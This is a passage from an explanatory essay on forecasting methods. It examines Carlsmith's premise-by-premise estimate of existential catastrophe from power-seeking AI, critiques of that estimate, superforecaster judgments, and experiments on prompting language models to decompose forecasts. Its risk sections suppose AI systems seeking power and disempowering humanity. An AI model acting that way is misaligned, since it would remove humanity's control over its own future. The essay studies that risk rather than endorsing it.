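The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which one of the premises is false, such as someone building dangerous systems out of curiosity when there is no strong incentive to build them. The estimate excludes disasters in which people misuse AI systems that work as intended, so it isn't a p(doom) for AI as a whole.

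The 5% estimate depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and raising the last to 100% gives 12.7%, while subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood and what he was thinking about. He also names two doubts that no single premise captures: detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it.

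Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but, as Bates later noted, didn't publish new probabilities for the premises. The published probabilities therefore no longer explain his estimate. Raising the disempowerment premise from 40% to 78% would be enough to produce the new figure, but smaller increases to several premises could also produce it.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, praised the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* but thought the risk was far higher than Carlsmith's estimate of 5%. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these figures, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the method.

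Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection and included a three-premise version in the report. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, about the same as the six-premise estimate. If the number of premises were causing the low result, the shorter version should have given a higher probability. But Carlsmith admits that the comparison isn't a strong test, because he had long been thinking in terms of six premises and already knew their product.

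Soares ran a similar check. On the three-premise version, he chose 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that six premises would give him a lower total, chose numbers quickly, and got 69%. Splitting the argument further had lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, though his beliefs hadn't changed. One person's quick guesses are weak evidence, especially when he expected the result, but the effect is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%, most of which comes from disagreement about AI.

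Carlsmith had also rewritten the tree to show how humanity might be fine, because people may think scepticism virtuous and so give any claim a low probability. Soares replied that this version needed only one thing to go right. If each of six things has about a 50% chance of going right, the probability that at least one does is 63 in 64, so this version favours the conclusion that humanity will be fine, as the original does. He argued that a real test would list things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive. His example has three: at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research community that takes the problem seriously (60%). Multiplied together, these give humanity only a 22.5% chance.

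Carlsmith replied that humanity doesn't clearly need all three. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. He thinks some arguments do require many separate things to be true, and that their probabilities should then be multiplied. One such argument is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. The skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides, and to make anything that links several premises a premise of its own. For example, if Trump's talent for campaigning would carry him through every stage, a forecaster should ask about that talent directly.

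Soares also had a more general reason to expect such links. If the first few steps of someone's detailed prediction come true, that person probably understands something, and the remaining steps become more believable. Sceptics can accept in advance that being wrong three times should make them trust the other side more, but this is hard to apply because they can't easily imagine how the world would look if the other side were right. Carlsmith agreed with the general point and said he had been thinking of revising his estimate for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may also be worlds in which humans lose control.

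### The other reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report, and Carlsmith collected them with his replies in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The philosopher David Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, or one in five million, and Soares's was almost four million times higher. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six premises and left out some of the numbers.

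Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then asked 21 *superforecasters*, people chosen for their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, about the same premises. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and the table compares them with Carlsmith's and Soares's numbers.

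| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5%, later above 10% | above 77% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. Medians can produce such a gap even when every forecaster is consistent, so it may not reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, though it looks like it. Suppose three people judge two premises. One says 10% and 10%, another 20% and 90%, and the third 90% and 20%. Their overall estimates are 1%, 18% and 18%, so the median is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%.

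Comparing one person's product with the same person's direct judgment avoids this problem. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, got 0.4% by multiplying and wrote in the comments on the collected reviews that he would have expected a couple of percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, also a reviewer, was more pessimistic than his own six numbers implied, and attributed the difference to the multiple-stage fallacy. So some careful people get lower answers by multiplying than they would give directly, but this inconsistency doesn't show which answer is better. The direct judgment could be too high because the person overlooked how many things have to go wrong.

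Forecasters can also give precise probabilities for a premise without agreeing on what it means. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, so both estimates could be right, but he wonders whether the difference is enough to explain so large a gap.

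### Replacing numbers with distributions

Bates, who posted *Dissolving AI Risk* under the name Froolow, thought Carlsmith's tree had the right structure but that single numbers left out too much uncertainty. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. He asked about the risk once someone has built artificial general intelligence, with no 2070 deadline, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. Multiplying the average estimates for the individual steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. For the experts alone, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

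Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Low answers affect such a product more than high ones do. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. About half of the results were below 3%, although around 5% of them were 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results, which is much more sensitive to very low values than an ordinary average. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

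The 1.6% figure is a geometric mean, not the chance of a catastrophe. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 1% risk and the other with a 19% risk, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance or bet on the catastrophe should use that number, not the geometric mean, which is between 4% and 5%.

The simulation described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, built with modelling software called Analytica, shows the same effect with Carlsmith's numbers. As the modellers made each input more uncertain, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the average hardly moved. They explain this with an equation for any two uncertain numbers x and y, in which E means the average:

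E(xy) = E(x) × E(y) + Cov(x, y)

If the uncertainties are independent, the covariance is zero, and the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Making the individual probabilities more uncertain without changing their averages therefore does not change the overall risk.

The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion if we reverse the tree, so that humanity survives only when six things all go right. More uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival, which would imply that we probably live in a dangerous world. The reasoning is mistaken, because uncertainty can't make the world both safer and more dangerous.

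Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. It suits their question, which is how likely it is that there are none at all, because greater uncertainty about their number makes that more likely. For AI, Bates argues that a wide spread is a reason to fund research into which kind of world we are in, and this holds even though 1.6% is the wrong summary.

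Survey respondents who give a high answer on one step may tend to give high answers on the others. The covariance in the equation is then positive, so the average of the respondents' individual products is higher than the product of their average answers. The gap between 18.7% and 23.2% could therefore exist even if every respondent was perfectly consistent.

Picking each answer from a different person removes these links. The Analytica model does much the same by treating the premises as independent. This may explain why a curve fitted to the reviewers' answers implies that half of such experts would be below 1%, even though the model gives the reviewers' median total as 9.15%. When optimists give low probabilities to most premises and pessimists give high ones, shuffling their answers creates many imaginary reviewers who give a low probability to at least one premise and so get a low total,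 even if few real reviewers would.

### Where the disagreements were

The gap between Carlsmith's total of 5% and the superforecasters' 1% comes mostly from the last two premises. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four gives the chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is 13.5% for Carlsmith and about 10% for the superforecasters. Carlsmith's probability that humanity would then lose control completely is eight times the superforecasters', and the two also disagree about whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last question as largely one of ethics, where skill at forecasting is less relevant.

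Disempowerment also accounts for the largest difference between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so humanity may get no warning. If there is a warning, he expects people to waste it, as he thinks they wasted the warning from Covid about pandemics. Carlsmith finds the Covid example fairly compelling, but expects that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, the response would include research bans and perhaps threats of war. In Bates's survey, experts gave this step an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, which implies about 48% for non-experts. Bates says this step explains almost all of the difference between the experts' total and the total for all respondents, but by the survey's averages it explains about three-fifths.

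People who think the risk is low have different reasons for thinking so. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) takes the six premises from a version of the argument that Carlsmith published in 2025 and criticises the arguments for alignment difficulty and power-seeking. He argues that an agent won't necessarily seize power, whatever harm that does, just because power is useful for almost any goal. Money would help him with many things, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to care so little about everything else that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity, and Thorstad thinks existing examples of AI systems with faulty goals fall far short of that. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer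 is weak evidence of how it would act, but his wider argument doesn't depend on it. The superforecasters, by contrast, thought alignment difficulty *more* likely than Carlsmith did, and were sceptical only of later steps.

Other researchers have used Carlsmith's tree to organise evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists its claims beside his premises, so a reader can see which part of the argument each piece of evidence supports. But a different set of premises would direct attention elsewhere. *Defending Alignment* discusses an analysis by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By Soares's rule of thumb, someone vaguely uncertain about both would say 25%, compared with 1.5% for six premises. The two arguments don't cover quite the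 same risk, since the shorter one concerns the next few thousand years. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises the same analysis as a "linear" model of risk and argues that, because its layers of protection depend on one another, someone with no idea how well each would work should put the chance of doom higher than it first appears. Carlsmith's reviewers could see the probabilities in his model, but to make an objection like Grossi's they had to question how the model was structured.

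Explicit models have sometimes settled long disputes. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how a model helped 20 of 22 organisations, including oil companies and environmental groups, agree on a plan for old oil platforms off the Californian coast after decades of deadlock. Carlsmith's tree produced no similar agreement. He moved only slightly towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments didn't persuade him and he wasn't sure how far their skill extends to questions about the distant future. He suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations matter. Differences in weighting are harder to argue about, and he thinks weighting may be where good forecasters have their greatest advantage.

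## What forecasting tournaments show about explicit reasoning

The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises get that name from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams of researchers competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They also ran experiments on their volunteers, so their data can show whether teaching people to reason more explicitly makes their forecasts more accurate.

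### How the Good Judgment Project won

IARPA asked 100 to 150 questions a year. Forecasters chose which to answer and could change their probabilities until a question closed. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that IARPA picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

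The tournament used the original Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". This gives twice the score defined earlier, so it runs from 0 to 2. Each day a question was open counted equally, which rewarded people for being right early.

After two years, the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were about 70% better than the simple average of a comparison group's forecasts. A US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports that this was a bigger improvement than the other four teams achieved combined. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute roughly 10% each to better recruits, training and teamwork, and another 35% to better statistical methods for combining forecasts.

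The combining formula gives more weight to people who have been accurate before and who update often. It then pushes the average away from 50%. One version, which Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, applied to the project's data, is

new p = p^1.5 / [p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5]

This adjustment turns 70% into 78%, which makes sense if forecasters have different evidence. When many people each say 70% for partly different reasons, someone who knew all of their reasons would be more confident than any of them.

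So the largest contribution to the win came from an explicit model, the formula that combined people's probabilities. Its success is a good reason to combine many forecasts by rule. But because the formula treats a probability from a spreadsheet exactly like one from intuition, its success provides very little evidence about whether each forecaster should use a model.

More elaborate models didn't improve on the formula. To predict the outcomes of 303 questions, Martin fitted *Bayesian networks*, which represent how variables depend on one another, to 694,442 forecasts. The formula was better than the networks at separating events that happened from events that didn't, though Martin had expected the most complex networks to beat it. The networks may have lost information because Martin had to sort continuous numbers into a few bins.

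One rival team, George Mason University's DAGGRE, built a large explicit model of the questions. Its market, described in *See Our Combo Markets*, let people bet on combinations of events and kept the resulting probabilities consistent with one another. DAGGRE lost, but the teams also differed in their recruits, training and methods of combining forecasts, so its defeat doesn't show that such models make forecasts worse. The experiments inside the Good Judgment Project are more informative because the researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions.

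### An hour of training

In the first year, some forecasters got no training and others got one of two short online courses. The probabilistic reasoning course covered comparison classes, averaging several estimates, using existing statistical models, and common biases such as overconfidence. The scenarios course taught people to question assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. From the second year, the project used a single course, which it revised as it learned from its best forecasters.

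Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared trained and untrained forecasters over all four years of the tournament. The training never took more than about an hour. In year 1, probability training improved Brier scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%. The gains in the next three years were 12%, 6% and 7%. (The abstract gives 11% as the top of the range, but the results show 12% for year 2.) In year 2, untrained forecasters scored 0.39 and trained ones 0.34, while giving every possible answer equal odds would have scored about 0.53.

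Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination, so it did more than make people cautious.

The benefit of training doesn't seem to come only from extra effort. Trained forecasters updated each question more often, but Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they allowed for the number and timing of updates. In year 4, trained forecasters also spent no more time on forecasting than untrained ones (3.7 hours a week against 4.1). But the untrained group didn't get a dummy course, so an hour of attention from researchers might still have made the trained group try harder, whatever the course contained.

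Probability training and scenario training tied in year 1. This counts against a special role for quantitative method, because scenario training concentrated on assumptions and causes and was close to what intelligence analysts already learned. However, the tie comes from Chang and colleagues, who included only people who answered more than 30 questions, 384 of them in year 1. Mellers and colleagues analysed about 1,600 people, including those who worked in teams, and found that probability training beat scenario training by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.026).

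Scenario training also involved numbers, since it taught people to make probabilities add up correctly and to use decision trees. It did no better than the course built around comparison classes and averaging, and perhaps slightly worse. That isn't encouraging for Ruth, but each course mixed many lessons, and the trees may have helped while something else in the course didn't.

### Comparison classes and other labels

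In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The project's best forecasters began at about 20%, because such events had happened in about 20% of past four-month periods. They then lowered their estimate as time passed. If the risk is spread evenly, a 20% chance for the whole period falls to about 11% when half the period has passed without such a death.

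Starting from a comparison class can still fail on a particular question. On one question, trained teams scored worse than untrained individuals, 1.44 against 1.31, after a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death on 11 December.

A base rate is about the simplest explicit model, since anyone can check the count and do the division, though choosing the reference class still takes judgment. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies thought it highly probable that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues calculate base rates that the agencies never discussed. About 4% of countries had or probably had nuclear weapons, and 13% had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, as did 17% of countries in the Middle East. The figures differ, but any of them should have made the analysts reconsider.

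In year 4, the project asked trained forecasters to label their written explanations with the principles they had used. Chang and colleagues then took each forecast's score (lower is better), adjusted it for how well other people did on the same question, and averaged the results for each label.

| Label on the explanation | Number of explanations | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
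| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| Any label | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| No label | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

An analysis of variance tested whether these differences were larger than chance would usually produce. Comparison classes were the only label with a significant benefit (p < 0.001). For models, p was 0.125, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight. This is weak evidence that models help, but it doesn't show that they are useless, and their average of 0.26 is closer to the score for comparison classes than to the average for all labelled explanations. The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, though the same people wrote many of them, so even the result for comparison classes is less certain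 than its p-value suggests.

These labels can't show what causes accuracy. The post-mortem label is associated with very poor scores, but people usually write a post-mortem because a forecast has already gone wrong. Labels for good methods can mislead in the same way. A forecaster might tick "models" because a reliable model happened to exist for that question, or because people who are good with numbers like models and would have done well without them. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to tell randomly chosen forecasters to use a model.

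The label also covers something different from Ruth's tree, because the training included instructions to look for existing models and polls, many of which rest on data. Even if consulting an election model clearly helped, that wouldn't show that people gain by multiplying six probabilities based on their own judgment.

### Fermi-izing

The project's best-known advice does recommend something like Ruth's tree. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) tell readers of *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* to break hard problems into parts they can handle. They call this "Fermi-izing", after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to make rough estimates of quantities that seemed impossible to know.

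Tetlock and Gardner give the example of Peter Backus, a single man in London who estimated how many potential girlfriends lived nearby. He started with six million people and multiplied by the share who were women (50%), single (50%), the right age (20%) and university graduates (26%). He then multiplied by the share he would find attractive (5%), the share who would find him attractive (5%) and the share he would be compatible with (10%). Tetlock and Gardner give the answer as about 26, but the figures they print multiply to about 20.

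Listing what an outcome requires plausibly helps forecasters answer the question they were asked instead of an easier one. Kokotajlo gives the example of whether tests would find polonium in the body of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. A forecaster might instead consider whether Israel would have been willing to kill him. Someone who lists what a positive test requires is more likely to notice that polonium decays, or that it could have got into his body in another way.

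Tetlock and Gardner's evidence is their observation that superforecasters surprisingly often produced very good probabilities from crude guesses. But superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters and differed from the rest in many ways. In year 2, they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They might have done just as well estimating the probabilities directly, and nobody had them use both methods for comparison.

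The project's experiments don't show that each of Tetlock's ten commandments improves accuracy. *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a page from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, nevertheless describes the commandments as "experimentally demonstrated" to improve it. Chang and colleagues write that they designed the training to win a tournament, and they leave it to future research to isolate the effect of each principle. The ten principles in the later courses didn't include splitting questions into parts, known as Fermi-izing. The project therefore never tested that technique on its own.

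Much of the other advice is about judgment that can't be written down as a rule. Tetlock and Gardner tell forecasters to find the right balance between overreacting and underreacting to news, and between overconfidence and underconfidence, but don't say where the balance lies. They compare learning to forecast to learning to ride a bicycle, which nobody does from a physics textbook, and say forecasting takes practice with clear feedback.

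Hickman gives an example of how splitting a question can go wrong. In September 2022 the question was whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman considered that Xi might die, retire, take a different title or lose a power struggle. Each was unlikely, but together they lowered Hickman's forecast that Xi would stay to 72%. The average forecaster on the platform said 94%, and Xi did stay.

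Hickman had treated the ways Xi could leave power as independent, although Xi couldn't both retire and be deposed. The deeper problem, which any list of possible disasters shares, was that it is easy to think of more possibilities and very hard to tell a 4% chance from a 0.4% one. Hickman still thinks models are almost always worth building, as long as the forecaster makes the final judgment by intuition.

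### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasters' explanations offer a test of the indicator claim, because they show how much a reader can learn about someone's accuracy from their reasoning. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used a computer program to score tens of thousands of these explanations. One question was whether North Korea would test a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. Some people wrote about Kim Jong Un's state of mind, while others noted that the last known test had been in 2017. The program looked for the second kind, which uses a comparison class.

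Forecasters who mentioned comparison classes more often in their explanations tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's data and 0.18 in a 2019 tournament. Accurate forecasters also weighed competing views more, using "however" where others listed reasons for only one side. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.20, respectively. Longer explanations were also correlated with accuracy, but less strongly.

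These correlations are easier to judge as probabilities. The table below shows the chance that a forecaster who is above the median on one measure is also above the median in accuracy, assuming both follow a bell curve. The last row uses the correlation Kokotajlo reports between accuracy in one year and the next.

| What the forecaster does more than most | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of above-median accuracy |
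|---|---|---|
| Ticks the "comparison classes" box | 0.15 | 55% |
| Writes about comparison classes (2019 tournament) | 0.18 | 56% |
| Writes about comparison classes (Good Judgment Project) | 0.32 | 60% |
| Scored well the year before | 0.65 | 73% |

Good explanations are a modest sign of a good forecaster, and claiming to use a good method is a weaker one. The forecasters' own labels correlated only weakly (0.29) with what the computer found in their text. The computer's scores were also averages over many explanations, so a single explanation would be weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill.

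Explanations can also improve without the forecasts improving. In year 4, the project told some trained forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the guidelines, not on accuracy. Those working alone wrote 62 words on average, compared with 46 for other trained individuals, and those in teams wrote 73, compared with 54 for other trained team members. Neither group was more accurate than its counterpart, though this kind of accountability had a small benefit in a regression over all four years.

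Karvetski and colleagues didn't measure whether forecasters built models or split questions into parts. Hickman reports that experienced forecasters like to use quantitative models, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often poor forecasters use them, which none of these studies measured. The indicator claim has some indirect support. Chang and colleagues found that people who did better on a numeracy test made more accurate forecasts in all four years. If numerate people are also more likely to publish models, a model would be a weak sign of accuracy.

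An observer who can get other information about a forecaster should usually rely on that rather than on how explicit the forecaster's reasoning is. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) say that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor. For people without a record, a short test predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance in other settings, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

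### How much of this applies to AI risk

The tournaments support the claim that learning a few explicit principles about probability improves people's forecasts. They don't show that building a model does, because no experiment varied model-building alone. A comparison class also works differently from a probability tree, because it starts from the frequency of a whole event rather than from opinions about its parts.

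Even the benefits of training might not extend to forecasting a catastrophe decades away. Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic that they do, because the project's lessons look like general skills for finding the truth, and people who did well on some kinds of question tended to do well on others. But those questions all concerned events at most a couple of years away, and forecasters saw their scores along the way. Tournaments with questions about AI are a closer test, though they too mostly cover events that people can check within a few years.

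Comparison classes are the method with the best support, but they are also among the hardest to use here if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of the proposed classes is relevant to AI catastrophe. Ruth could still look for base rates for parts of her tree, such as how often companies release products with known safety problems. But she would have to rely on her own judgment, as Tomas does, for the step in which humanity loses control.

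## Experiments on decomposition with language models

Direct forecasting and decomposition are easier to compare in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, than in people. Someone who has just given a direct forecast can't forget it before trying a decomposition. With a language model, a researcher can ask the same question in two separate conversations and include instructions to break it into parts in only one of them, so the first answer can't influence the second.

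The models have also become much better forecasters, so the older experiments tested weaker forecasters than the newer ones did. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* that the best models still trailed the combined forecasts of experienced people. By November 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) described forecasting systems built on language models as "now competitive with expert human forecasters" in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*.

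### A large gain with a simple explanation

The blogger niplav (2024) ran an early test on GPT-4, using 100 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The model either gave a probability directly or built a tree like Ruth's and multiplied the probabilities in it. The test used the log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores −0.69 in natural logarithms. Direct forecasts scored −0.439 and tree-based ones −0.206, which is like raising the typical probability given to the right answer from 64% to 81%.

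But the direct instructions told GPT-4 to give only a number, which left it very little room to reason, since it reasons mainly by writing. niplav, who had expected multiplication to do worse, guessed that multiplying pushed probabilities too close to zero but that the extra reasoning more than made up for this.

Decomposition can also lead a forecaster to look for facts they would otherwise have missed. An experiment can show whether the multiplication itself helps only if both methods use the same amount of thought and information. As a simple control for thought, niplav proposed telling the model to reason step by step without telling it how.

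### Thirty-eight ways of asking

Schoenegger and colleagues ran something close to that control. They tried 38 prompts (instructions given to a model) on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answers to the 100 questions became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web. The researchers compared 37 of the prompts with one that just requested a probability, without forbidding an explanation. The table gives some of the results. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

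| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | – | 13.4 |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Split into events and combine their probabilities | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Start from a prior and update it with Bayes' rule | +0.030 | 19.9 |

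Of these differences, only the harm from the Bayesian prompt was statistically significant in the main analysis, which corrected for the number of prompts tested. The base-rate prompt's small benefit was significant in a simpler test that ignored the repeated use of the same questions and models. This benefit fits the tournament finding that forecasters who use comparison classes tend to be more accurate.

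The two prompts that asked for decomposition did slightly worse than the bare request. For splitting into events, the margin of error runs from about −0.004 (a small benefit) to +0.018, which rules out a gain like the one GPT-4 showed. Reasoning step by step did better than either, as niplav's explanation would predict, though the researchers compared each prompt only with the bare request. Decomposition also didn't push forecasts towards zero, as the multiple-stage fallacy would, since the average forecast was 46% with either prompt and 45% without them. However, the prompts let the models decide how to combine the parts, so the models may not have multiplied the probabilities.

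These models had little knowledge for any prompt to draw out. Their average scores, between 0.208 and 0.227, were only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. Without web search, they may have had no better information about the parts of a question than about the whole, in which case splitting the question would help little.

A second study added o1 and o1-mini, models trained to reason at length before answering, and tried longer prompts on the same questions. None of these prompts reliably helped. One prompt written by superforecasters made the Brier score worse by 0.023. It instructed the model to think of two or three related statements and give new odds for the event if each were true, but not to estimate how likely those statements were, so the model had no sound way to weigh the new odds.

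Prompts can matter more than these results suggest. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that replacing its standard prompt with a simpler one cut a model's score from 70.6 to 65.3 (higher is better). The whole prompt changed, so it isn't clear which part caused the drop.

### Researching the parts

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that decomposition improved forecasts when a model could research the parts. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read all of this, along with the research on the main question, and gave a final probability. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it read only the research on the main question.

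To see how much this result depended on the particular questions, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the 500. The forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples, which is suggestive but just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

Even if the improvement is real, decomposition may not be the cause. The forecasts with sub-questions used more research, some of it gathered two days later. The two days probably mattered little for most questions, which could stay open until the end of December. The extra research is a more serious problem, and a fair comparison would have done the same amount of additional research on the main question. The experiment also can't show whether multiplying probabilities helps, because Gemini 3 Pro combined the material by judgment rather than with a formula.

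The improvement came entirely from calibration. Better calibration lowered the Brier score by 0.018, while slightly worse discrimination raised it by 0.008. Across the full set of 1,499 questions, only 29% of the answers were yes, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Anything that lowered a model's forecasts could therefore have improved its calibration, even without adding information about the events. Bosse and colleagues don't report whether the sub-questions lowered the forecasts. The same effect could have helped multiplication in niplav's test, because multiplying tends to lower probabilities and only about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions end in a yes.

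### Starting from a formula

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for explicit structure. Its system first looks for a suitable quantitative model and uses it to calculate a base probability. It then lists factors that the model leaves out, checks that they don't overlap, and gives each a number by which to multiply the odds. For example, a base probability of 20% is odds of 0.25 to 1. If one factor doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 1.5, the odds become 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%.

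On questions that closed in April and May 2026, the structured version did better than letting the same model search the web and reason freely, for all three models tested. With GPT-5.4, the structured version improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on another market, Kalshi. Both scores beat those of the forecasts implied by market prices, which were 0.149 and 0.106.

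In a smaller test on 90 Polymarket questions, the structured version was more accurate than the free one at medium and high levels of reasoning effort, even though it made fewer searches. More information therefore doesn't explain its advantage well. The advantage was largest at low effort, so structure may partly substitute for thinking time.

Much of the gain seems to come from the base probability, which is often closer to an insurer's formula than to Ruth's tree. To predict which range a share price would end in, GPT-5.4 nearly always used a standard statistical model of prices with volatility figures from real markets. On 369 questions about whether a price or other value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the adjustments improved this only to 0.094. The structure barely improved GPT-5.4's score on Polymarket's sports questions (0.254 to 0.252) but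 helped more on Kalshi's (0.226 to 0.212).

Cao and colleagues also tested the multiplication separately. On 37 events, multiplying the odds scored 0.076, while letting the model weigh the factors in prose scored 0.082. This is close to the comparison Ruth needs, but 37 events are far too few for such a small difference to be reliable.

Multiplying odds is a form of Bayesian updating, which harmed forecasts more than any other method in the table above. The newer system had better models, web search and a calculator, and it usually started from data. Any of these differences could explain why a method that harmed forecasts in one experiment helped in another.

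### Repetition, consistency and arithmetic

Answering several related questions also gives a model several attempts at much the same problem. Yuan and colleagues measured how much repetition alone helps. They tested GPT-5.1, with web search, on 1,587 questions. Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same question improved the Brier score by 6.6%.

They also had the model forecast related questions, such as the chance that an event wouldn't happen, and then adjusted the answers to obey the laws of probability. The adjustment alone improved the score by only 2.8%. A second model, trained to reconcile the forecasts, improved it by 9.3% when it read the reasoning behind them and by 2.7% when it didn't. A model without this training made the answers perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. So making the forecasts consistent did little for accuracy, and most of the trained model's improvement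 depended on the reasoning it read.

Combining different forecasters can also help, even without splitting the question. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 groups of models. In 11 of them, a weighted average of two weaker models' forecasts matched or beat the strongest model. With 1,121 pairs to choose from, some of those results may be due to luck.

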